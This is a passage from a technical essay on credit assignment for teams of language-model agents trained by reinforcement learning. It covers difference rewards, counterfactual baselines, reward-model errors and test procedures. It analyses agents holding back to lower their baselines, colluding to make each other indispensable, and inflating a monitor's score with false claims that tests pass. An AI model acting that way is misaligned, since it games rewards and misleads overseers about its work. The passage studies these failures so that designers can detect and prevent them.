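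The intermediate potentials cancel over a whole run. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) shows that the discounted extra rewards add up to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the first state and s_T the last. If the last state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which no action can change. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) proves that shaping of this form leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged when several agents learn together. It also proves that any other extra reward based on moves between states changes the equilibria in at least some games.

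Devlin and colleagues write the difference reward as the team's reward plus an extra term, the negative of the score without the agent. This term subtracts the teammates' score at each step and never returns it. Their alternative, Counterfactual as Potential (CaP), uses the score without the agent as the potential. In the example of the notes, let the potential be what the coder would score from that point without the planner. It is 0 at the start, 0.9 after the planner shares, 0 after it withholds, and 0 at the end. With no discounting, the rewards are:

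| Reward and first choice | Step 1 | Step 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference reward, shares | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Difference reward, withholds | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Potential-based, shares | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Potential-based, withholds | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The potential-based reward gives the planner 0.9 for making the coder more capable, then subtracts the same 0.9 at the next step. The totals match the team's scores, so sharing is again the best choice.

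Devlin and colleagues infer from the proof about other extra rewards that difference rewards must change the equilibria in at least one task, and the planner's notes are an example. Their own experiments were unlikely to reveal the problem. In one, 100 agents spread themselves over five stretches of beach, and in the other, four agents moved around a grid to observe points of interest. Each agent saw only its own position, so its moves couldn't influence where its teammates went in the same run or what they would have scored without it.

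In those experiments CaP beat the shared reward. A second method, DRiP, adds hand-written potentials to the difference reward. It learned up to 23.8 times faster than difference rewards alone or ended with results up to 196 per cent better. But DRiP preserves only the equilibria of the difference reward, so in the example of the planner's notes it would still favour withholding. Devlin and colleagues therefore recommend CaP to designers who need the guarantee and DRiP to those who care only about performance.

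The guarantee for CaP holds only if the designer calculates the potential when the agent enters a state and uses the same number when the agent leaves, because the potential changes as the teammates change. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, the potential must also depend only on the state, not on the other agents' actions. In a team of language models, the potential would depend on what each agent has learned from the messages so far. Guarantees for potentials that include learned communication are an open problem, according to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*.

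#### A possible case in the wildfire simulator

Moghaddasi's wildfire agents learned from one-step difference rewards added up over later steps. Each reward was the amount of burning that an agent prevented in that step, which it can do only while there is still a fire. Suppose a crew can put out a small fire now and earn 3 units of credit, or hold one edge of it for ten steps and earn 1 unit each time. Holding the edge earns 10 units in total, so the crew gets more credit by letting the fire burn.

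The results don't suggest that this incentive dominated, since the difference reward led to less burning than the shared reward. One test fire, which Moghaddasi chose in advance, burned out at step 69 under the difference reward but kept spreading until the 100-step limit under the shared reward. A weaker version of the incentive could still have reduced performance. Retraining with the baseline subtracted only from the current decision would show by how much.

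### Baselines taken from past performance

When counterfactual runs are impractical, a designer might compare an agent with its own past performance. Poor work now would then lower the standard for later work. Economists call the human version the ratchet effect, in which workers hold back because they expect this year's output to become next year's target.

Whether an agent gains by holding back depends on how the designer updates the baseline. Suppose the baseline is a running average that moves a tenth of the way towards each new score. An agent that scores 20 points below its best in one run loses 20 points of credit in that run. Its baseline is then 2 points lower in the next run, 1.8 points lower in the one after, and so on, which raises its credit by the same amounts. These gains eventually add up to 20 points, so the agent gains nothing overall, and it loses if later credit counts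 for less than present credit.

A fixed trial period is much easier to exploit. Suppose the coder's average over ten trial runs becomes its baseline for the next hundred. A coder that could score 80 but scores 60 in the trial loses at most 200 points of credit and then gains 2,000.

Counting negative credits as zero also lets an agent gain by lowering its own baseline. If the baseline is the score from the previous run, a coder that always scores 80 earns no credit, while one that alternates between 60 and 80 earns 20 in every second run. If negative credits counted, the second coder would lose 20 in each of the other runs, which would cancel its gains.

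Ordinary training gives agents little reason to hold back in any of these schemes, because the update for an action uses credit only from the same run. Agents do have a reason to hold back if one training run contains several tasks and the baseline carries over between them. The incentive can also arise if the designer trains many versions of an agent and keeps those with the highest accumulated credit. A language model might also respond to a description of the scheme in its prompt, since some of Malenfant's models changed their behaviour according to the share of the reward they were offered in the prompt.

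The visible sign that an agent is lowering its baseline is that it does worse in the runs that set the baseline than on matched tasks immediately afterwards, with no training in between. The simplest remedy is to compare each answer with other answers the current policy gives to the same request, and to carry no baseline over between runs.

Everitt and colleagues' caution about their redesigned recommender also applies when the designer uses a model to predict normal performance. Their click-prediction model has to represent the user as they were before earlier posts changed their opinions. Similarly, a baseline model fitted to recent runs in which an agent held back would predict the reduced performance as normal.

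### Shared weights and fading solo skills

Many teams use one language model for every role, with different instructions for each. Training the model as a planner also changes how it behaves as a coder, which changes the score the coder would get alone.

Training gives agents an incentive to lower their baseline if the code lets gradients pass through it. Suppose the planner's credit is the pair's score minus the coder's solo score. Each unit of some general coding skill adds 2 points to the pair's score and 5 to the solo score, because a good plan partly makes up for a lack of skill. If the code differentiates the whole credit, each unit of skill lowers the credit by 3 points, so training removes the skill. The pair's score then falls by 2 points for each unit removed.

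The designer can prevent this by treating the solo score as a constant during each update, which most machine-learning libraries allow with a single command. The update then increases the skill, because only the 2 points count. The designer should also check that the code doesn't train on the text of the solo runs with the sign reversed, since that would directly teach the model to fail when it works alone.

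Sharing weights doesn't by itself create this incentive. The team's gradient for a shared model is the sum of the gradients for its separate roles, and a valid baseline leaves each of these unchanged on average. The solo score may still drift during training, but only as a side effect.

This could happen, for example, in the system that Nie, Mei and colleagues (2026) describe in *World Models as Adversaries*. They train simulated traffic to expose weaknesses in a self-driving car. One model controls all the other vehicles, and each vehicle's label determines whether the model drives it as ordinary traffic or as an attacker. To calculate an attacker's credit, they switch its label to ordinary and measure how much better the self-driving car does. They combine this with a second comparison in which every attacker's label is switched at once.

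Nie and colleagues treat the switched results as baselines that don't depend on the attacker's actions. This holds within a single update, but the same model produces both the attacks and the ordinary driving used for comparison. If training made the ordinary driving gentler, the car would score higher in the comparison, and every attacker's credit would rise even if the attacks hadn't improved. Attackers gain from a higher comparison score here, rather than a lower one, because they aim to lower the car's score. Using a frozen copy of the original traffic model for the comparison would prevent this.

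#### A teammate that gets worse alone

An agent can get worse at solving problems alone even when the agents have separate weights. In CCPO, the Solver's solo result is the Thinker's baseline. If the Solver's solo success rate falls from 60 to 40 per cent while the pair still solves 70 per cent of problems, the Thinker's average credit rises from 0.1 to 0.3. The proof that this baseline is harmless assumes the Solver's parameters are fixed, so it doesn't cover this case.

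CCPO offers some protection because the Solver's own reward includes its solo result. But if the Solver gets worse at working alone, the Thinker looks more helpful. This reduces the weight on the solo result, which weakens the Solver's incentive to regain its solo skill.

The published figures show no sign of this. Li and colleagues tested three trained Solvers alone on MATH500, and each did better than the same base model had done as an untrained pair (54.0, 46.2 and 74.4 per cent). The untrained Solvers' solo scores would be a fairer comparison, since a Solver sometimes does better without a Thinker.

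To detect fading skills, a designer can record each agent's solo score at regular points in training and check whether it falls while the team's score holds steady. One remedy is to calculate the baseline with frozen copies of the teammates. This stops the drift from inflating credit, but the baseline removes less noise as the real teammates change. Another remedy is to include some solo runs in training and reward agents for doing well in them, which protects the skill itself.

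### Making each other indispensable

With a valid baseline, an agent can't lower its own baseline within a run, but it can lower a teammate's. Two agents could therefore both raise their credit by lowering each other's baselines.

Suppose two agents each write half of a program. Each can write a half that also works by itself, or one that works only with the other half. An agent's credit is the team's score minus the score the team would get without that agent's half.

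| Coder 1's half | Coder 2's half | Team score | Coder 1's credit | Coder 2's credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| works alone | works alone | 80 | 80 − 60 = 20 | 80 − 60 = 20 |
| needs the other | works alone | 77 | 77 − 60 = 17 | 77 − 0 = 77 |
| works alone | needs the other | 77 | 77 − 0 = 77 | 77 − 60 = 17 |
| needs the other | needs the other | 75 | 75 − 0 = 75 | 75 − 0 = 75 |

Neither coder gains by making its own half dependent on the other's. A coder that does so loses 3 points of credit if the other half works alone and 2 if it doesn't, the same amount the team loses. But if both coders do it, each one's credit rises from 20 to 75 while the team's score falls from 80 to 75.

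In economics, payments based on marginal contributions have the same weakness. Under Clarke's version of the public-project payments described earlier, people pay only if their report changes the decision. Suppose a bridge is worth 20 to each of two neighbours and would cost a third person 60. Honest reports add up to −20, so the town doesn't build it.

If only one neighbour claims that the bridge is worth 100, the town builds it. That neighbour has changed the decision and must pay 40, the net loss to the other two, for a benefit of 20. If both neighbours claim 100, the town would build the bridge even without one of them, so neither has changed the decision alone and neither pays. Each gains 20, and the third person loses 60. Each false report removes the other neighbour's payment, just as each coder's dependent half removes the other coder's baseline.

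Agents that learn separately have no reason to start such an arrangement. Each update compares an agent's own actions while its teammate's behaviour stays fixed, and the independent half is always better. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* reports that separate policy-gradient learners converge to a Nash equilibrium in Markov potential games, where a single function tracks what any agent gains by changing its behaviour alone. The team's score is such a function here, and the only equilibrium is for both halves to work alone. Noisy training of language models may not follow the theory closely, but it does not systematically favour the dependent halves.

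Training can create that push by rewarding agents for each other's credit. If a program gives both coders the average of their credits, each coder's reward rises from 20 to 75 when both halves become dependent. This is an easy mistake to make when one model plays both roles. Selecting pairs of agents by their combined credit has the same effect. Agents that work together repeatedly and remember earlier runs could also return favours, if their training counts credit over all those runs.

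One sign of the problem is that several agents' credits rise together while the team's score stays level. In the example, the credits add up to half the team's score at first and twice the score at the end. A high total isn't proof, because agents with different skills may really need each other. A better test is to compare how well each agent's part runs without the others in work from an early checkpoint and in work from the current one.

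Rewarding both coders with the plain team score would remove the gain from collusion, since colluding would lower each coder's reward from 80 to 75. Shapley credit would also remove it, giving each coder 40 when both halves work alone and 37.5 when neither does. Because Shapley values add up to the team's score, a move that lowers the score can't raise every agent's credit, though a few agents might still gain at the expense of the rest. Shapley credit also brings the alignment problems described earlier.

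If the designer wants a team that can survive the loss of a member, the most direct solution is to reward this in the score. A score that weights the full team's result at 90 per cent and the average result with one coder missing at 10 per cent would be 78 for the independent halves and 67.5 for the dependent ones. Every agent would then have a reason to keep the others replaceable.

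## Reward-model errors in the baseline and how to test for them

When a reward model produces the proxy reward, it has to score both what the team did and what the team would have done otherwise, and it can be wrong about either. Write M for the proxy reward, T for the true objective and e for the reward model's error, so that M = T + e for any input. An agent's measured credit is then

M(actual) − M(counterfactual) = [T(actual) − T(counterfactual)] + [e(actual) − e(counterfactual)]

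The first bracket is the agent's true credit, and the second is false credit, which depends only on how far the two errors differ. If the monitor overrates every program written for one request by 0.2, the errors cancel and the credit is correct. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, make the same distinction for a model that picks the best of several answers. Only errors that differ between answers to the same prompt affect its choice.

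Errors are most likely to differ when the two inputs look different. A transcript with one message deleted may still contain replies to the missing message, and a monitor that normally scores complete conversations may score it lower as a result. Suppose the monitor scores the intact transcript 0.7 and the edited one 0.3, while both are truly worth 0.6. The errors are +0.1 and −0.3, so the agent whose message was deleted receives a credit of 0.4 when it should receive 0.

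Errors can also hide a real contribution. Park's monitor gave working programs 0.73 on average and failing ones 0.61. With those scores, an agent that turns a failing program into a working one earns 0.12, although its true credit is 1.

If the reward model's random errors on the two inputs each have variance v and their correlation is ρ, the false credit has variance 2v(1 − ρ). Subtracting the counterfactual reduces the noise from the reward model only if ρ is above one half. Two intact transcripts that differ in one redrawn message seem more likely to meet this condition than an intact transcript and a damaged one.

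### When deletion only adds a constant

The harm from a wrong baseline depends first on whether its error varies with the message being credited. If the baseline comes from a coder and reviewer that never saw a plan, it is the same on average whichever plan the planner wrote.

Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this in the paper that introduces C3. Deleting a message changes what the later agents read, which shifts every credit at that turn by the same offset. The shift doesn't change how the messages rank, and extra runs don't shrink it. Its size is at most the range of expected scores that the later agents' inputs can lead to, times the total variation distance between the distributions of those inputs with and without the message. (Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event.) When later agents read the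 message word for word, the distance is close to its maximum of 1, so the bound is close to the full range of expected scores and the designer has to measure the offset.

For example, suppose the monitor scores the results of four plans at 0.75, 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60, and the result without a plan at 0.30. Subtracting the no-plan score gives credits of 0.45, 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30. Subtracting the four plans' average of 0.675 gives 0.075, 0.025, −0.025 and −0.075. The order and the gaps are the same, but every credit in the first set is 0.375 higher. Some of that offset may be the real value of having a plan, and some may come from the monitor scoring work done without a plan too low.

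Chen and colleagues measured the offset in a team of three models (a Reasoner, an Actor and a Verifier) on 150 maths questions. For each question, they compared the average score after four sampled Reasoner messages with the score after an empty message. They looked separately at the half of the questions where the choice of message most affected the final answer:

| Sampled messages | Questions | Average offset | Middle half of offsets | Exactly zero |
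|---|---|---|---|---|
| led to different scores | 52 | +0.02 | −0.08 to +0.19 | 3 |
| led to equal scores | 23 | −0.01 | 0 to 0 | 22 |

The offsets in the first row nearly cancel on average, but their mean absolute size is 0.20. Part of that is chance, because each average with a message comes from 16 runs scored 0 or 1. If the team solves a question half the time, the standard error of that average is at least 0.125. The zeros in the second row come almost entirely from questions that the team always solved or always failed. Replacing the empty message with a fixed placeholder made no detectable difference.

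These scores came from checking the final answer, so they contain no reward-model error. They measure how the team performs without its first message. Chen and colleagues discuss scores from a language-model judge only as a source of extra variance. But a judge that consistently marks down damaged transcripts adds an error that more runs won't average out.

The offset stops being constant if the designer deletes a message from the finished conversation and keeps the replies. Suppose two plans lead to equally good programs, and the monitor scores both intact conversations at 0.70. The coder quotes the first plan line by line and follows the second without quoting it. With the plan deleted, the first conversation repeatedly refers to missing text and scores 0.30, while the second scores 0.60. The first plan therefore gets a credit of 0.40 and the second 0.10, so training favours plans that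 get quoted. This error can occur even if the program runs without the plan file, because it comes from how the monitor scores the conversation.

### How a constant offset can still do harm

A constant offset leaves the average update of a basic policy-gradient learner unchanged, but many training programs process the credits further. One common step is clipping, which limits how far one batch of runs can change the policy. In the version that Chen and colleagues use, an action stops contributing to the update once its probability has risen by 20 per cent if its credit is positive, or fallen by 20 per cent if its credit is negative. They apply the limit to each token, but the effect is easier to see when it is applied to whole messages.

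Suppose the planner writes a detailed plan in 20 per cent of runs and a brief one in the rest, and the detailed plan scores 0.2 higher. Measured against the planner's average score, the detailed plan's credit is +0.16 and the brief plan's is −0.04. Repeated updates on one batch can raise the share of detailed plans to 36 per cent, because samples of the detailed plan stop raising its probability at 24 per cent, but samples of the brief plan keep lowering the brief plan's probability until it reaches 64 per cent.

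Adding an offset of 0.4 makes the credits 0.56 for the detailed plan and 0.36 for the brief one. Both credits are positive, so each raises the probability of its own plan. Once the detailed plan reaches 24 per cent, only the brief plan's credit still affects the update, and it favours the brief plan. The batch can therefore raise the share of detailed plans only to 24 per cent, even though the credits rank the two plans correctly.

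Subtracting the average credit of several messages written at the same turn removes the offset, whatever caused it. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (Polezhaev, Liskavets et al., 2026) uses this kind of baseline to train a model that advises an agent partway through a task, comparing the results of 16 pieces of advice given at the same point. The program has to subtract the average before it applies any limit to the credits. If it caps credits at 0.4 first, the best two of the four plans above tie, and subtracting an average afterwards can't separate them. If it first counts negative credits as zero, a large negative offset can turn every credit at that turn into zero.

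An offset in an agent's credit does more damage when credits are converted into shares of the team's reward. Suppose the reviewer's credit is 0.1, and the planner's true credit is 0.1 for a good plan and 0 for a useless one. The planner's share is then 50 per cent for the good plan and 0 for the useless one. If an offset of 0.4 is added to the planner's credit, the shares become 83 and 80 per cent. The good plan still ranks higher, but it raises the planner's share by only about 3 percentage points instead of 50, which leaves almost no incentive to write it.

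Comparisons between agents fail because the offsets differ between turns. Deleting a planner's message leaves a visibly broken conversation, while a reviewer's message comes last and can be deleted without trace, so the planner will seem more valuable. Someone who ranks the agents by credit to decide which one to drop could then drop the wrong one.

### What continued training does to the errors

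Training raises the proxy reward, so it rewards an agent as much for inflating the monitor's score of its output as for improving the program. The choice of counterfactual determines whether the agent's credit includes that inflation.

Suppose the reviewer learns to end with a confident statement that all the tests pass, which adds 0.2 to the monitor's score and changes nothing in the program. Against a fixed default review without such a statement, the reviewer's credit for adding it is 0.2 however common the habit becomes. Against a review redrawn from the current policy, the credit depends on how often the reviewer already does it:

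| Share of reviews with the statement | Credit with it, fixed default | Credit with it, redrawn review | Credit without it, redrawn review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.20 | +0.18 | −0.02 |
| 50% | 0.20 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| 95% | 0.20 | +0.01 | −0.19 |

Once nearly every review contains the statement, the actual and redrawn reviews carry the same error, and the subtraction removes it. The reviewer's typical credit is then close to zero, even though the monitor overrates almost every run. Small credits are therefore no evidence that agents aren't gaming the reward model. The incentive to include the statement also remains, since a review with it still earns 0.2 more than one without it.

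The same thing happens when a single model learns from groups of answers. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small model on maths problems with a language-model judge as its only reward. Some of their judges accepted worthless answers, such as a lone bracket. In a group of eight answers of which the judge accepts a share q, each accepted answer gets a rescaled credit of

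√(7(1 − q) / 8q)

The credit for an accepted answer is about 1.9 when the judge accepts a fifth of the group and 0.3 when it accepts nine-tenths. As a worthless answer becomes more common in the group, the average reward approaches the rate at which the judge accepts that answer, and the credit for giving it shrinks.

A designer can train on the redrawn comparison, because it is less noisy, and also log a second comparison with a fixed default. A message from the agent's starting model is a good default because it leaves the conversation intact. A growing gap can mean real improvement or growing error, so the designer also needs a check that doesn't depend on the monitor.

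### A test procedure

The tests below use a fixed sample of requests that the designer sets aside before training and runs again at each saved checkpoint.

1. Log the actual and counterfactual scores separately.
2. Score both results again with a check that training doesn't use.
3. Recompute the counterfactual with frozen copies of the agent's teammates from an earlier checkpoint.
4. Compare credit rules at equal distance from the starting models and at equal proxy reward.

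#### Logging both scores

If an agent's credit rises from 0.10 to 0.40 because the team's score rises from 0.70 to 1.00 while the counterfactual stays at 0.60, the team seems to be improving. The credit can rise by the same amount if the team's score stays at 0.70 while the counterfactual falls from 0.60 to 0.30. This second pattern is a warning sign, because the agent gets more credit while the team does no better. The two patterns look the same in a log that contains only credits.

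Testing the monitor before training starts also helps. The designer can take finished conversations, delete a message that can't have affected the program, such as a greeting or an acknowledgement, and score them again. Any change in the score is an error caused by the deletion. Repeating the test with a placeholder instead of a deletion shows whether the gap itself affects the score. Chen and colleagues found that deleting a message and replacing it with a placeholder are equivalent, but their scores came only from the final answer, so their finding doesn't settle this.

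#### Checking with something independent

Afrin and Shihab prove that judges' scores can't reveal an error that all the judges share, so adding more judges can't replace an outside check. If every judge gives a damaged transcript 0.3, its true value might be 0.3, or it might be 0.6 with every judge underrating it by 0.3. The scores and the amount of disagreement are the same in both cases.

For the planner, coder and reviewer, the hidden tests are the obvious check, because they run only the final program and a gap in the conversation can't affect their results. If the hidden tests give different results for the actual and counterfactual programs in a fifth of 200 requests, the average true credit has a standard error of about 0.03, which is small enough to distinguish a true credit of 0.10 from one of 0.40.

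Where there are no tests to run, the check will be noisier, and its noise can look like an error the judges share. If a designer estimates each judge's error by subtracting the check's result from the judge's score, any mistake in the check shifts every estimate by the same amount. Afrin and Shihab suggest using two checks whose mistakes are independent of each other and of the judges' errors. The designer estimates the judges' errors once with each check and calculates the covariance between the two sets of estimates, so the checks' noise drops out on average. A human rating and an exact test would suit this better than two related language models, which may make the same mistakes.

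#### Freezing the teammates

The outside check shows whether the counterfactual result really got worse, but it doesn't show why. A coder that has stopped writing error handling, for instance, lowers the reviewer's baseline because it produces worse programs alone. Running the counterfactual again with the coder from an earlier checkpoint separates this from errors in the monitor. Suppose the monitor's scores for the actual and counterfactual results have gone from 0.70 and 0.60 to 0.70 and 0.30:

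| True score, actual | True score, counterfactual | True score, counterfactual with frozen teammates | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | the monitor underrates the counterfactual |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 | the teammates have got worse without the agent |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | the monitor overrates the actual result |

In the first case, the designer should change the form of the counterfactual or the monitor. In the second, the monitor is roughly right, and the designer should change the teammates' training instead. In the third, the counterfactual score is accurate and the error is in what the team actually produces. Real results will often mix these causes. If the designer has retrained the reward model between checkpoints, they must score the old and new transcripts with the same version, or a change in the reward model will look like a change in the agents.

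#### Comparing credit rules at equal optimisation

A credit rule may reduce gaming only because agents learn less under it. To rule this out, the designer saves checkpoints throughout training and compares the rules' true scores at matched points, not just at the end.

One way to match them is by KL divergence from the starting models. For agents that act in turn, the team's divergence is the sum of each agent's average divergence, given what that agent read:

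KL(team) = Σᵢ E[ KL(πᵢ(· | hᵢ) ‖ πᵢ⁰(· | hᵢ)) ]

Here πᵢ⁰ is agent i's starting policy, and the average is over runs of the current team. Wolf and colleagues used this kind of comparison for single models. They pooled checkpoints from each method's training runs (usually eight), grouped them by KL divergence, and plotted each group's average true score.

Divergence alone isn't enough, because noisy updates can move a model a long way without raising its score. The designer should also compare checkpoints with the same proxy reward. For Park's experiment, this would mean comparing the final counterfactual team, whose monitor score was 0.63, with an earlier checkpoint of the shared-reward team that had the same score. If that checkpoint also passed 60 per cent of the hidden tests, stopping early would have worked as well as counterfactual credit. If it passed far fewer, the credit rule probably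 did reduce gaming.

### Ensembles, retraining and predicting loopholes

Researchers have tested several ways to make reward models harder to game. The experiments below all scored complete answers from a single model, and none tested a remedy on counterfactual inputs.

#### Several reward models at once

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They combined the models' scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. With best-of-n sampling of up to 12,500 answers, the lowest score and the penalised mean showed no over-optimisation, but the plain mean did when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With reinforcement learning, the lowest score and the penalised mean also needed a small penalty on KL divergence to prevent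 over-optimisation. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

Those results probably overstate the protection. The same larger reward model labelled the training data and served as the true objective, so the labels had no flaws for all five models to learn, apart from the random mistakes that Coste and colleagues added. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it, because all the members made similar errors. Ensembles whose members differed from the start of pretraining did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a group of evaluators gave a smoother reward than a single one, but the reward still rose late in training while accuracy on school maths problems fell.

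Afrin and Shihab's formula for the variance of the average error explains why extra judges help only up to a point. If J judges have errors of variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the variance is

σ² (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

If the judges' errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.6, averaging five judges reduces the error variance to 68 per cent of a single judge's, and adding more judges can't reduce it below 60 per cent. If all the judges score conversations with gaps too low, averaging doesn't remove the false credit, and there is no disagreement between their scores to reveal it.

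Cautious scoring can also inflate an agent's credit, because it lowers the baseline that is subtracted. Suppose three judges score the actual conversation 0.70, 0.70 and 0.65, and the same conversation with one message deleted 0.60, 0.55 and 0.30. The mean scores give a credit of 0.20. Taking the lowest score for each conversation gives 0.65 − 0.30 = 0.35, because one judge scored the conversation with the deletion much lower than the others did. A penalty for disagreement has the same effect if judges disagree more about conversations with deleted messages. Calculating a credit from each judge and then taking the lowest would give 0.10. That is more cautious, but it can change how an agent's messages rank, so a designer would have to test it.

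#### Retraining on new outputs

The gains Wolf and colleagues got from retraining the reward model flattened after about three rounds and depended on how each round restarted the policy. A policy that continued from the previous round's over-optimised version couldn't recover, even with a newly trained reward model, so restarting from the original model each round was most reliable. For a team, this suggests restarting every agent after retraining the reward model. Averaging the reward models from all the rounds did no better than using the latest one.

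Retraining the reward model only on conversations the team actually produces corrects just one of the two scores being subtracted. In the example of the damaged transcript, it might reduce the error on the intact conversation from +0.1 to zero but leave the −0.3 error on the damaged one, so the false credit would fall only from 0.4 to 0.3. The labelled data should therefore include counterfactual conversations, especially pairs that end in the same program and differ only in a missing message. Giving both conversations the same label would teach the reward model to ignore the missing message. A simpler option is to avoid damaged inputs, as C3 does, by redrawing the message and having the later agents respond to the new one.

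#### Predicting which flaw an agent will find

Lyu and colleagues tested whether a designer can predict before training which of a judge's flaws a model will exploit first. For each of 14 kinds of worthless answer, they measured how often the model gave it and how often the judge accepted it. They call the product of the two rates the answer's exposure. The model almost never produced such answers on its own, so they first added some to its fine-tuning data.

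Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main training runs. The first exploited answer had the highest exposure in all 12 but the highest acceptance rate in only 6. When one kind of answer was blocked by rule, predictions made before training were right in three of four runs. They were also right in all six further runs, where only two kinds of answer were added, at 3 to 3.8 per cent of the fine-tuning data.

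The method predicts only the first flaw. In several runs, a different worthless answer, which the judge accepted more often, took over later. The evidence comes from one 1.5-billion-parameter model and a list of answers known in advance, and exploitation occurred only on hard problems.

A designer could adapt the method to counterfactual credit by multiplying how often an agent writes a certain kind of message by the false credit such a message earns. To find the false credit, the designer would score both the actual and the counterfactual conversation with the monitor and with the hidden tests. For the planner whose plans get quoted, auditing only the intact conversations would miss the flaw, because both kinds of plan score 0.70 there and the difference appears only when the plan is deleted.
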